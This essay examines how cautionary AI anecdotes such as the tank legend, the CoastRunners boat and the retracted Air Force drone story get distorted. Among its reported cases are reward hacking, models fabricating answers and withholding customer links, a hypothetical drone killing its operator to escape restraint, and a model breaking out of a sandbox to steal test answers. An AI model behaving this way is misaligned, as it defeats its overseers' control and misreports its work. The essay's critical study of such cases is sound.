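# Sourcing standards for cautionary anecdotes in AI safety arguments and teaching

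## What is a cautionary anecdote, and how can one be wrong?

A cautionary anecdote about artificial intelligence (AI) is a short account of an AI system going wrong, told to warn or teach. Lecturers, journalists, textbook writers and people arguing for regulation all use these stories. Usually the system did what its makers told it to do rather than what they wanted. Many of the stories spread by word of mouth for years before anyone wrote them down, which makes them hard to check. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gathers 26 accounts, most of them directly from the researchers involved, partly because nobody knew how accurate the oral stories were.

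The boat race is a clear, well-documented example. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent (a program that acts in some environment) that they had trained to play the video game CoastRunners. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. The reward was the game's score. Most people take the point of CoastRunners to be finishing the race, preferably ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The agent ended up circling in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

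This is usually called specification gaming, which means satisfying the literal objective a system was given without achieving what its designer intended. That definition is nearly word for word from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). Many researchers call the same thing "reward hacking", though some use that term only for what happens during training. For measurement, *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation. The circling boat meets both conditions.

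Some of the most popular cautionary anecdotes do not fit the label neatly, because they involve a system that had a fine objective but learned from bad examples.

### The tank story

Perhaps the most retold of these anecdotes is about tanks. In the usual version, given in full in Jeff Kaufman's *Detecting Tanks* (2015), the US Army wanted a neural network (a program that learns to classify things from labelled examples) to spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers took 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, trained the network on half of each set, and found that it sorted the other half perfectly. The Pentagon then ran its own tests, and the network did no better than chance. It had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. Nobody has found a primary source for the story, meaning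 a paper, report, log or recording in which the people involved set out what happened. Gwern Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects dozens of retellings, which differ on nearly every detail, including the decade, the country, whether the tanks were Soviet or made of plywood, whether the sun shone on the tanks or on the empty forest, and whether the clue was the weather or how the film was developed. One person remembers hearing a version about pigeons in 1984. When a teller cites a source, it is fairly recent and leads to nothing earlier.

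Branwen's candidate for the origin is an incident that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled in a 2013 email. About fifty years earlier, at a meeting in Los Angeles, Fredkin had heard a speaker present a network that could detect tanks in a picture, and had suggested that it was merely telling bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody in the room could have checked this at the time. In Branwen's reconstruction, people repeated the remark because it was a good one, and gradually came to state Fredkin's suggestion as fact. Later tellers added details, such as how the researchers discovered the flaw, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published a version in 1992. Kaufman noticed that an article by Dreyfus and a co-author that year introduced the story as a "legend", while Dreyfus's book of the same year used almost identical wording without that word. The reconstruction is partly conjecture,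 and it relies on Fredkin's memory of a remark he made half a century before. Still, the project that Branwen thinks Fredkin heard about, by Laveen Kanal and N.C. Randall, seems to have processed its photographs in a way that discarded overall brightness. If that identification is right, the real system probably could not have had the flaw described in the story.

### Five ways a story can mislead

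A story can fail its listeners without being a fabrication. At least five things can go wrong:

1. The event never happened. No one has traced an army network that sorted tank photographs by the weather.
2. Someone offered a hypothetical and later tellers reported it as an event, as with the US Air Force drone that supposedly killed its own operator in a simulation.
3. Researchers built a failure on purpose and later tellers made it an accident, as with the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.
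4. A real event gained details. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025), a teaching text on the boat race, calls CoastRunners an Atari game, which OpenAI's original post does not.
5. A real event lost the conditions that limit it, as when people say that GPT-4 hired a worker to solve a CAPTCHA and leave out that a researcher had suggested the hiring site.

The categories overlap. If Branwen is right, the tank story describes an event that never took place, and it also began as a suggestion that people later retold as an event. Often "it never happened" is all people can conclude until someone works out the story's provenance, the chain of sources through which it reached its present teller.

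Strictly speaking, an apocryphal story is one that people tell as fact but nobody can trace to an original event. Calling a story apocryphal is therefore a weaker claim than saying that nothing like it happened, which makes such stories awkward to catalogue. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms from AI, lists the tank story as *Incident 29*, and its editors describe it as "potentially apocryphal". Because an incident record has fields to fill, the entry still names the United States government as the alleged developer, deployer and victim of the system, and dates the incident to 20 September 2011. According to Branwen's collection, someone posted a comment that day calling the story probably apocryphal.

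An embellished story is about a real event but has gained false details or lost details that matter. Some embellishments do far more damage than others, and calling the boat-racing game CoastRunners an Atari game does almost none. The researchers ran the game on a platform that they had announced two weeks earlier in OpenAI's *Universe* (2016). The platform offered both Atari games and Flash games that run in a web browser, and neither that post nor the one about the boat race says which kind CoastRunners was. Dharna and colleagues also call it an Atari game, although they set out to verify the historical accuracy of their anecdotes. This shows how easily a detail can enter a story, but the lesson is the same for either kind of game.

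A subtler change to the same story does affect the lesson. Krakovna and colleagues wrote that the agent received a "shaping reward" for hitting green blocks along the track. Shaping rewards are intermediate rewards that make a hard goal easier to learn, and a reader would naturally assume the researchers had added this one. In OpenAI's account, the targets and points were part of the game, and the researchers' mistake was to assume that a high score meant a well-run race. A student who hears the shaping-reward version learns to be careful when adding rewards. The original lesson, to distrust a ready-made measure, probably applies more often.

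An anecdote can also lose some details and gain others in the same retelling. According to Branwen, the organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, where AI got its name, proposed that ten people work for two months in the hope of a significant advance on one or more problems. In the popular version, they expected one graduate student to solve computer vision over a summer.

### What a story is for

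Whether any of these errors matters depends on the teller's purpose. There are roughly four purposes: explaining an idea, showing that something is possible, showing how common it is, and moving an audience to act. Each needs different evidence, and much of the trouble comes from using a story that is adequate for one purpose to serve another.

A story can explain an idea without being true. Krakovna and colleagues introduce specification gaming with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that this included his food. They call it a myth, so no reader needs proof that Midas existed. An illustrative story is an invented or hypothetical one that the teller openly presents as such. It still needs a correct mechanism, and the tank story is weak on this point because the mechanism varies between versions. In some versions, the network fails on new photographs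 of the kind it trained on, which points to overfitting, meaning that it had memorised its examples. In others, it fails only on photographs from a new source, which points to dataset bias, meaning that it had learned a real pattern that happened to hold in one collection of pictures. The remedies differ, and Branwen observes that some tellers do not seem to realise they are describing different faults.

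One real case is enough to show that something is possible. Philosophers and computer scientists call this an existence proof, and it doesn't show how often the thing happens. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whom Branwen quotes, provides a good one for the failure in the tank story. He ran a project to recognise 54 classes of insects from photographs. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol one box at a time, which meant one class at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. The classifier did surprisingly well. Then a saliency map, an image showing which parts of a picture influence the result, revealed that the classifier was using the bubbles and not the insects. This is a first-hand account, a statement by someone who took part in or directly observed the event, and it includes how the mistake arose and how the team found it. Anyone who wants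 to show that a network can learn the background by accident can cite Dietterich's case instead of the tank story, which explains the idea well but can't serve as an existence proof.

Researchers can also use a staged demonstration to show that bad behavior is possible. They choose the conditions and test whether a system behaves badly under them, so the conditions are part of the finding. Dharna and colleagues mostly leave such tests out of their collection because they wanted surprises that came up while people were trying to do something else.

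Even many striking cases can't show how common a failure is, because people tell stories about the runs that went wrong and seldom count the ones that did not. Measuring the rate requires counting both. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight settings in which a language model could score well by doing something unintended, and recorded how often it did. In one, a model had to complete a set of tasks from text files, one of them empty, and they counted how often it made up an answer without reporting the problem. In another, a customer-service model had to send every customer a link for rating its work, and they measured how much more often it withheld the link from a hostile customer than from a friendly one. Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least sometimes in most of the settings. They also compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning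 on reasoning tasks, and found that the training raised the rate of gaming by 32 to 170 percent.

Unlike an anecdote, figures like these give some evidence of propensity, meaning how likely a system is to behave in a given way in ordinary use. But the researchers designed all eight settings to make gaming easy, and newer models have since replaced many of those they tested. A rate from a constructed test is better evidence about ordinary use than a video of a boat, though it does not measure ordinary use directly.

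People most often use a story to move an audience to act, but that is where a story does the least to support the case. A case for regulation, or for spending money on safety research, needs evidence that the harm is likely and bad enough to justify the measure, and that the measure would help. The boat story provides none of that evidence. OpenAI called the behaviour "harmless and amusing" in a video game and argued separately that designers often cannot write down exactly what they want, so they use imperfect measures, which sometimes lead to dangerous actions. That argument might be right or wrong, but a listener who remembers only the burning boat has not heard it. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) accept that anecdotes are useful for illustrating what a model can do and for drawing attention to worst cases. They recommend that researchers report alongside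 each anecdote how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances, because later readers, including the press, tend to exaggerate.

Speakers rarely keep the jobs separate. A lecturer may open with the tank story to explain a concept and end by asking the audience to worry. By then, some listeners will have taken the story as evidence.

### What people disagree about

Hardly anyone defends presenting a known falsehood as fact in a research paper. The three disagreements are about less formal settings and about consequences.

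Summerfield and colleagues argue that when some AI safety researchers produce work that is not credible, the whole field suffers. They are discussing weak research, though, and whether a doubtful story in a lecture does comparable harm is an empirical question. A listener might learn that the tank story is a legend and discount everything else the lecturer said, or might not care, or might never find out.

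By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had listed around 60 examples of specification gaming, and the number of known examples has grown since. Having so many real cases available supports the conclusion that nobody has an excuse for using a doubtful one, though someone could also take it to mean that one bad example does no harm, because the point stands without it.

The last concerns norms, and people have long disagreed openly about it. Neil Fraser, retelling the tank story in 1998, said it might be apocryphal but that "it doesn't really matter", because it perfectly illustrated the problem with neural networks. Branwen considers the same story as a possible "noble lie" and rejects it, arguing that fiction already has far too much influence on how people discuss AI risk.

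## Is it acceptable to tell a story that is probably untrue?

*Neural Network Follies* (Fraser, 1998) remarks that the truth of the tank story doesn't matter, and there is a decent argument for this. A story told to explain an idea succeeds if the listener understands the idea, which here is that a network can pass a fair test and still be useless. In all 200 photographs, tanks and clouds go together, so a network that detects tanks and a network that detects clouds give the same answer every time. Holding back half the photographs for a test doesn't help, because the two networks give the same answers on those too. The researchers could tell which network they had only by testing it on a photograph with one clue but not the other, such as a tank in sunshine. A student can follow this reasoning without believing that the army ever took the photographs.

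Teachers have long used fables to illustrate a point without being accused of lying. *AIs as Modern Genies* (Schneier and Raghavan, 2026), an essay for general readers, compares AI systems to the genies of folklore, and no reader will conclude that genies exist. Its evidence comes from news reports that readers can look up, such as one about an AI agent that got its user into a full gym class by cancelling other people's reservations.

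Fraser told the tank story differently. The essay sets it at the Pentagon in the 1980s, where the army planned to fit each tank with a camera that would warn the crew of threats. The scientists lock half their photographs in a vault, and the military ends up with a multi-million-dollar mainframe that can tell whether it is sunny. The story reads as history until the last paragraph, where Fraser admits that it may be untrue and immediately concludes that it is virtually impossible to understand any trained network with more than a few dozen neurons. Fraser adds that investors are wary of trusting such networks to predict the stock market, but gives no other case to support the conclusion. If the story's truth doesn't matter, then the story is no reason to believe the conclusion, and Fraser needed to give one.

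Some students have since read a version that presents the story as fact. Branwen's collection includes a passage from a 2003 computing textbook by Linda Null and Julie Lobur that closely resembles Fraser's version. In both, the authorities become the "proud owner" of an expensive machine for detecting sunshine, and both call this the biggest problem with neural networks. But the textbook states, without Fraser's caveat, that the US military carried out exactly such a project. Perhaps Null and Lobur had read Fraser, or perhaps both versions come from an older source.

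### Explaining and proving

Many of the people who retold the story evidently used it as evidence, though a defender of Fraser could reply that readers ought to recognise it as an illustration. In Branwen's collection, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus use it to support the claim that a network must share the human brain's size, architecture and socialisation before it will generalise as people do. Royston Goodacre and colleagues, who had the story from a BBC television programme, conclude in a 1994 tutorial for chemists that researchers should choose their training examples with care. Dennis Polis, in a 2012 book about God and the mind, concludes from it that training a neural network is "mindless". These writers reached very different conclusions, which is easier when a story is undocumented and each teller can adjust the details to suit the moral.

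The essay *What is Evidence?* offers a way to check whether the story could support any of them. An event is evidence about something only if it would have happened differently had the truth been different. A machine that beeps when someone enters the winning lottery numbers is no help if it also beeps for losing ones. Let E be the claim that an army network really failed in this way, and S the fact that a listener hears the story. Then, by the usual rule for updating odds:

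odds of E after hearing the story = odds of E before × P(S | E) / P(S | not E)

People repeat the tank story because it is funny and has a moral, and Branwen notes that even writers who are sure it is a legend can't resist retelling it. So a listener is about equally likely to hear it whether or not the army made the mistake. The last fraction is then close to 1, and someone who started at odds of one to four should stay at roughly those odds. If the listener also learns that people searched for years without finding a report, the odds should drop, since a real project, even a classified one, would probably have left some trace after half a century.

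A similar distinction came up in an argument about real results. In December 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour and briefs policymakers on its findings, published a fundraising post called *Help keep AI under human control*. One of Palisade's findings was that some models cheat at chess by hacking their environment. Commenters argued about whether an organisation that wants to persuade people can fairly go looking for alarming examples. One of them, who disclaimed any opinion on Palisade's own work, distinguished two reasons a listener might not share a speaker's view. Sometimes the listener doesn't yet have the idea, and an example can supply it. At other times the listener has the idea but doubts that the world is like that, and then only evidence should change their mind.

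*Inferential Distance* defines the gap between two people as the number of steps or concepts they must share before one can get a point across to the other. The commenter's distinction matters because missing concepts and missing reasons need different remedies. For instance, people often ask how an AI system could take over, and a speaker might describe an engineered virus to make the idea concrete, without claiming that this is the likely method. The commenter still thought the practice risky, and admitted to not having checked for a real example of it working as described.

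A teller can check whether a story is serving as an illustration or as evidence by starting it with "suppose". Suppose some researchers photographed all their tanks on cloudy days. The explanation of why their test misled them still works, but listeners are no longer led to believe that this happened to the Pentagon, which had plenty of money and careful scientists. If the talk is weaker without that belief, the teller was using the story as evidence that competent people make this mistake, so it has to have really happened. The check is imperfect because concrete details also make a story easier to remember, and losing them may explain some of the difference.

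Fraser's defence applies to the reasoning about tanks and clouds, but not to the claim about the Pentagon or the conclusion about every network with more than a few dozen neurons.

### Telling it as a parable

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of advanced AI, told the story but tried to be honest about not knowing whether it was true. In the 2008 version that Branwen quotes, he opens with "Once upon a time", then says he has seen several versions, sometimes cited as fact, and has never found an original source. He later calls the story a parable "which might or might not be fact".

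There is a lot to be said for this, because it misstates nothing, takes a sentence or two, and tells readers exactly what is missing so that somebody can look for it. Branwen, for example, began searching because the story would have been so useful for AI safety, and because Yudkowsky had cited only a secondary source when using it for that purpose. Several people looked for more than half a decade before Branwen concluded that the story was a legend.

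The 2008 wording, "might or might not be fact", was a fair account of what people knew at the time, but since that search, a lecturer who repeats it makes the story sound more likely than it is. A disclaimer about an unverified story needs revising when someone tries to verify the story.

Disclaimers are also easily lost in retelling. Hubert Dreyfus used the word "legend" in one version of the tank story and dropped it in a later one. The word "parable" is a weak disclaimer even when it is kept, because a parable is a story with a moral and some stories with morals are true. In 2017 the New York Times reported that Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had offered the tank story as a "classic parable". In the next sentence, the newspaper stated without qualification that the Army had trained a program to tell American tanks from Russian ones with 100 percent accuracy.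 Readers who already know the legend will take "parable" as a warning, but others probably won't.

Even Branwen's debunking has been distorted in retelling. In a post to the nettime mailing list, Mateos (2017) recommended Branwen's page and pasted in its summary, which advises people to use real examples and not to repeat the story, but then said that Branwen considered the legend "relevant nonetheless". The slip is understandable, because Branwen does think the underlying fault is real, but it turns advice against using the story into something close to permission. A few retellings can't show how much of a label most listeners retain.

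### Branwen's objections

Branwen gives several reasons, of varying strength, for rejecting the story as a "noble lie", Plato's idea of a falsehood told to the public for its own good.

The most general complaint is about the influence of fiction such as *The Terminator*, which inevitably comes up in discussions of AI risk. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) raises a related worry, that tales of AI wanting to survive, seizing resources and manipulating people reveal more about the tellers than about language models. This is a fair reason not to present another fiction as fact. But *The Terminator* influences people even though everyone knows it is fiction. If the problem is that invented stories shape what people expect, the same complaint applies to openly labelled parables and to the stories of Midas and the genies. The expectations a story creates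 would then matter more than whether it is true. The tank story is about a dull mistake involving the weather, so it at least doesn't teach anyone to expect a malevolent machine.

Branwen also objects that listeners can't learn from a myth how common or how serious the fault is. A single true story is little better on frequency, but it does show how much damage one failure did, whereas people telling an invented story can choose whatever amount makes the best ending. In the usual version of the tank story, the network goes from perfect scores to guessing. Branwen cites 2011 work by Torralba and Efros, who tested classifiers trained on one collection of photographs on other collections. A car classifier that was 57 percent accurate on its own collection managed 36 percent on a different one. That is a bad loss, but the classifier had still learned something about cars, and performance did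 not fall to near zero in any of the pairings. These figures are old and come from a simpler kind of classifier than a modern neural network, but anyone who has told the story since 2011 could have used them.

A third complaint is that stories about tanks don't help people who build diagnostic tools, because they need real cases to test their tools on. They do need real cases, but they can create them deliberately, as researchers did when they built a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. And Branwen's own page contains evidence that the tank story has been some help. In 2017 Henderson and Rothe quoted Yudkowsky's version as a motivation for a program that shows which parts of a picture influence a classifier. When they tried it on an image of a tank, covering the treads disrupted the classification, but covering the sky did not. This result, from a real network, was the opposite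 of the parable's. The parable was still useful as a hypothesis, which people could test without believing the story.

Branwen also worries that the story encourages complacency, because it makes neural networks look like toys and their failures look amusing and easy for anyone to diagnose by comparing the photographs. Writing around 2017, Branwen had in mind adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network that otherwise works well. Schneier and Raghavan describe a more striking case from July 2026, when OpenAI gave an unreleased model a hacking test in an isolated environment and the model broke out onto the internet and into another company's systems to steal the answers. People whose idea of AI failure comes from the tank story would not expect a failure of this kind.

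But the complacency argument is mostly advice about which stories to choose, and it has little to do with whether the tank story is true. If somebody found the army's report, the story would still be about a feeble system whose mistake someone spotted by looking at the pictures, and it would leave an audience just as complacent. The story of the burning boat is true, and it is funny too.

The story's falsity does matter in one way. If Branwen's reconstruction is correct, later tellers made up the reassuring part, where people catch the mistake. The record of a real failure might have contained no such scene.

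Branwen prefers other examples partly for their content. Collecting better photographs can often fix a network that learned from unrepresentative ones, but more data does not fix a system with the wrong objective, and a more capable system will pursue that objective more effectively. Branwen thinks a wrong objective is the more dangerous fault, and the tank story directs attention to unrepresentative data instead.

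### What deceiving people costs

The difference between the two faults matters when somebody proposes a law. A legislator who had learned about AI risk from the tank story might sensibly require companies to train on representative data, but that would not address the boat's fault. The commenter in the Palisade discussion listed regulation aimed at the wrong danger as one of several harms of deception. Another was that someone might later fix the fake warning sign and announce that the problem was solved. Anyone who had relied on the sign and still objected would then seem to be changing their standard after it had been met.

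Both of those harms can happen even if nobody discovers the deception. That is awkward for defenders of noble lies, who usually assume that the lie leads people to the right conclusion and hope that they won't find out. The other harms the commenter described do depend on discovery. Opponents have more reason to look for weak arguments when serious regulation is being considered, so an argument that survived for years in lectures may fail just when it is needed. Exposure could also turn the debate into what economists call a market for lemons, where buyers who can't tell good used cars from bad ones stop paying for good ones. Researchers can measure how much trust a teller loses, but the commenter offered predictions without citing any cases.

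The commenter was also thinking of people who oversell experiments, and a legend in a lecture probably does less harm than that. Still, the harm may not be negligible, because short accounts of AI misbehaviour do reach lawmakers. Palisade Research reports that Scott Perry, a member of Congress, cited its findings in a House hearing.

Defenders of vivid demonstrations argue that many people won't think about much more capable systems until they see something concrete happening now. That may well be true, and it is probably the best practical reason for using stories. But it is a reason to find a real example, describe what actually happened, and argue openly from there to what might happen later.

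Some people would object to a useful falsehood even if it had no bad effects. Someone who uses false evidence to worry listeners has decided for them how worried they should be. This wrongs them even when the worry is justified, because they believed they were judging for themselves. The commenter similarly thought deception was wrong as a matter of rules and character as well as consequences.

Most people who tell the tank story as fact presumably believe it, so this objection doesn't apply to them. *on lies and liars* uses a broader definition that would cover them, in which lying means communicating information that predictably makes people more wrong. By that standard Null and Lobur's textbook passage is a lie, which seems harsh on two writers who may have trusted a source. Most people would call it a mistake. The definition is more useful before telling the story, when the teller can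 ask what the audience will believe afterwards. If the story is presented as a real event, listeners will believe in an army project that probably never failed in that way, which the teller can avoid by beginning with "suppose". A teller who wants to keep some history can tell the history of the legend instead.

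## Does a false or exaggerated story cost its teller credibility?

Colonel Tucker Hamilton could have avoided a good deal of trouble by presenting his story about a drone as hypothetical. In May 2023 Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke in London at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit on the future of air combat. Robinson and Bridgewater described the talk near the end of *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, a long write-up for the society, under a heading about whether Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, was already here. In their account, a drone in a simulated test had to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone got points for destroying sites, and when the operator told it to leave one alone, it killed the operator. The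 trainers then taught it that it would lose points for killing the operator, so it destroyed the communication tower the operator was using to restrain it.

They quoted Hamilton as saying "We were training it in simulation", which is hard to read as a hypothetical. The next speaker in their write-up, Matthew Brown, was another Air Force officer. He was working on a series of fictional stories about future operations, meant to get decision-makers thinking about new technology, and Hamilton's story would have fitted in that series.

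Wood (2023) says that by 1 June the Guardian was reporting the simulation as real. Gizmodo described how the story spread through Vice, Insider and Twitter. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) examined one tweet shared hundreds of times. The tweet reduced the story to five short sentences, and the word "simulation" appeared only in an attached screenshot. Tuquero (2023), in *U.S. Air Force didn’t conduct AI simulation*, examined a 2 June Instagram video that claimed the drone "had a mind of its own".

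The society added a correction to its summary the same day. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. He said the Air Force had "never run that experiment" and would not need to run it to realise that this was "a plausible outcome". Air Force Times reported a denial from Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, who added that Hamilton's comments were probably "taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

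These two explanations don't fit together very well, since misspeaking would be Hamilton's mistake and taking him out of context would be the reporters'. The quoted passage is several sentences long and describes what "we" trained the system to do and how it responded. If Robinson and Bridgewater quoted him accurately, those sentences were misleading unless he also said that none of it had happened.

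### Did anything happen at all?

Fact-checkers working from the same statements reached slightly different verdicts. Tuquero, writing for PolitiFact, rated the claim false. Full Fact, more cautiously, said that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run, but that there was no evidence the incident had occurred as described. Channel 4 said that it had no access to internal documents and that the story's only source appeared to have retracted it. The War Zone's *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* suggested that press officers at headquarters might not know about an obscure, entirely virtual test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, where Hamilton commanded a group.

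The guarded verdict is better, though the practical difference is small. The only evidence for the story is Hamilton's own account, which he has withdrawn. A suspicious reader could point out that an officer who had embarrassed the Air Force would come under pressure to retract even a true story. Full Fact could not find the source of the thought experiment either, so the only description of its origin is the phrase "outside the military".

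### Was it a plausible outcome?

Hamilton fell back on the claim that the outcome is plausible even though nobody ran the test. That claim is about how such a system would work, so people can examine it without any Air Force records.

Suppose there are *n* missile sites worth one point each, and the operator lets the drone hit a fraction *p* of them. If the drone may fire unless someone tells it not to, then obeying earns it *pn* points. With the operator dead or the tower down, it can earn all *n*. The gain from silencing the operator is therefore

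n − pn = (1 − p)n.

A penalty for killing the operator removes the incentive to do so if it is larger than the gain, but destroying the tower brings the same gain with no penalty. So far the story makes sense, including the attack on the tower.

The story doesn't make sense if the drone needs the operator's approval to fire, because killing the operator would leave the drone unable to earn points. Robinson and Bridgewater's account says the human gave the "final go/no go", which doesn't make clear whether the drone needed a yes before firing. The War Zone asked whether a system that needed human approval had somehow been able to rewrite its own parameters. It also asked why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could have made such attacks impossible.

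The story has another problem if the drone learned by trial and error. The simulation would have to include the operator and the tower as things the drone could hit, and the drone would have to hit them during training before it could learn that doing so earned reward. Paul Scharre, who helped develop Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons, said in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* that reinforcement learning systems often do surprising things, but usually because they take directions literally or find a way to exploit their reward, and rarely because they understand the situation and turn on their controllers. He gave the example of a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell so that it could never lose.

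The outcome is therefore plausible for some designs and not for others, and an audience of air force officers and engineers might have usefully discussed which designs to avoid. Presenting it as a test result made that discussion seem unnecessary, since people don't usually ask whether something could happen once they hear that it did.

### Who lost trust in whom?

Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had set up the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told DefenseScoop that the quick retractions helped, but that "the damage was done". By his account, the story confirmed the worst fears of people who already distrusted the military's use of AI, and when the retraction came, they decided that it could have happened anyway. They went on believing roughly what Hamilton had first told them and thought worse of the Air Force for it, without concluding that he was an unreliable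 witness. This is somewhat different from the loss of credibility that people warn false stories will cause.

Hamilton did suffer personally. Shanahan said Hamilton had probably "absorbed shots from all quarters", and thought the criticism unfair because he considered Hamilton one of the few career insiders who understood the subject. Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, worried that the episode had made it harder for the Pentagon to show that it was proceeding cautiously. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon policy director, argued that a thought experiment like this one should increase confidence, because it showed people thinking about safety before they had built anything. His argument is unconvincing because Hamilton did not originally present the story as a thought experiment.

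These are informed impressions of how the public reacted, given by a few people with Pentagon careers or close professional links to the Pentagon, and nobody had asked members of the public themselves.

Wood wrote that the retraction came only a day after the Guardian's report, but that critics of autonomous weapons used the report to point out the dangers of such systems. If so, a false story can help the cause it supports, at least for a while. Anyone who argues that false stories backfire has to show that the later harm is larger than this early benefit, or that it falls on people who never benefited.

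Sceptics of AI risk used the story too. Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, an essay by the technology critic Cory Doctorow, says at the start that the event didn't happen, then asks why Hamilton told the lie. Doctorow answers that the lie serves a commercial purpose, because a drone clever enough to see that its operator is in the way may be dangerous but is also a very powerful weapon. He argues that AI companies benefit if the public fears their products for being too powerful, and lose out if the public notices that the products often work badly. He uses the critic Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that repeats a seller's boasts. By its end, the essay treats existential risk in general as a sales pitch.

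This is weak reasoning about Hamilton. He wasn't selling anything, and Doctorow himself finds it odd that an officer would make up a story suggesting his whole department should be shut down. But it is the kind of spillover people in AI safety worry about, in which people treat one person's false story as evidence about the motives of a large group who had nothing to do with it.

Doctorow still believed in reward hacking, however, which is the fault the story illustrates. The same essay gives another example of it, a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner that was supposed to minimise collisions and learned to drive backwards because its only collision sensor was on the front. Hamilton probably did not change Doctorow's opinion of the industry either, since the essay complains about a whole year of people telling spooky stories about AI. The essay is good evidence that sceptics will use a false story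 when they get one, but much weaker evidence that such stories make people sceptical.

An essay in Quanta Magazine opens with two embellished stories. The historian Yuval Noah Harari had told television audiences how GPT-4 deceived a hired worker, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel Prize winner and pioneer of neural networks, had told a London audience in July 2025 about a chatbot that copied itself to another server. Both left out instructions that researchers had given the systems. The essay gets much of its force from these omissions and goes on to conclude that such stories are really "marketing copy". It also argues against the idea that machines want to survive, drawing on interviews with the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell and the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo. These arguments don't depend on the omissions, but readers reach them after learning that two famous people left out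 the important part. The magazine later had to correct its own account of what the researchers did in one of the tests.

### The story since 2023

Stratton and Kehrt handled the drone story well when they reported on military AI for The War Horse later in 2023. They told it with some relish but immediately followed it with the Air Force's denial and Hamilton's remark about plausibility.

Hamilton's story seems to have reappeared as fact two years later. *The HAL dilemma* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that obedient AI is more dangerous than rebellious AI. Its examples of things that have already happened include "military simulations" in which drones may disable communication links that get in the way of a mission. The commentary doesn't identify the simulations, so it may be referring to another exercise, but the resemblance to the tower in Hamilton's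 story is very close. If it is the same story, leaving out the operator's death has made it harder to recognise and easier to believe.

The drone story also matters to the commentary's argument. The other two examples are a stock market crash involving high-speed trading programs and YouTube's recommendation of inflammatory videos, and the commentary describes all three as systems "eliminating obstacles—including humans". Trading programs and video recommendations can do a lot of harm, but neither removed a person who stood in the way of its goal. Only the drone story comes close to supporting that phrase, and the version in which the operator dies supports it best.

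Some of the original coverage has also stayed online in a misleading form. In December 2025, Task & Purpose still had the headline *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation* above text that its editors had corrected on 2 June 2023. In May 2026, the headline of TweakTown's *AI-powered drone kills US military official during training exercise* still presented the death as real, though the line beneath it put the killing in a simulation and the Air Force's denial appeared several paragraphs down. A copy of Robinson and Bridgewater's summary on Readwise, a service for storing articles, was saved before the correction and doesn't include it, so someone who reads only that copy won't learn of it.

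A few pages show that a writer searching for an example in a hurry can easily find one that looks real, but they can't show how many people still believe the story. A later reader who checks the example will blame the writer, not Hamilton.

### Have safety advocates cried wolf?

The wider accusation is that people who warn about AI have raised so many false alarms that the public has stopped listening. Kevin Roose, a New York Times technology columnist, said at the newspaper's DealBook Summit in December 2024 that AI safety advocates had a "crying wolf problem" because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

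Roose was talking about forecasts, which are different from stories. Hamilton said that something had happened, and he was in a position to know whether it had. Someone who says there is a chance of disaster next year can't check yet, and may have been right about the chance even if no disaster happens.

A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose a listener doesn't know whether a speaker is careful, with 5 percent of their stories false, or careless, with 40 percent false. If the listener checks one story at random and finds it false, the odds that the speaker is careless rise eightfold. Now suppose the speaker had put the chance of a disaster this year at 10 percent, while a rival had put it at zero. A year without a disaster had a probability of 0.9 on the speaker's view and 1 on the rival's, so it shifts the odds towards the rival by a factor of only about 1.1. After ten such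 forecasts and ten quiet years, the factor is nearly 3. Forecasts can also damage a reputation, but it takes many of them to do as much damage as one false story.

The calculation about stories assumes that the listener chose one at random. Opponents look for the worst one, and a bad story found that way is much weaker evidence about the speaker. Audiences rarely learn how the opponent chose it.

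One writer sympathetic to the advocates had not seen any critic cite a failed forecast, so the writer asked on Twitter for specific predictions of AI catastrophe that had since proved wrong. Nobody sent one that qualified. The writer admitted that the search was not very thorough, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and most of the writer's followers were on the same side of the debate. But critics had a good reason to reply if they had an example, and their replies contained other complaints instead.

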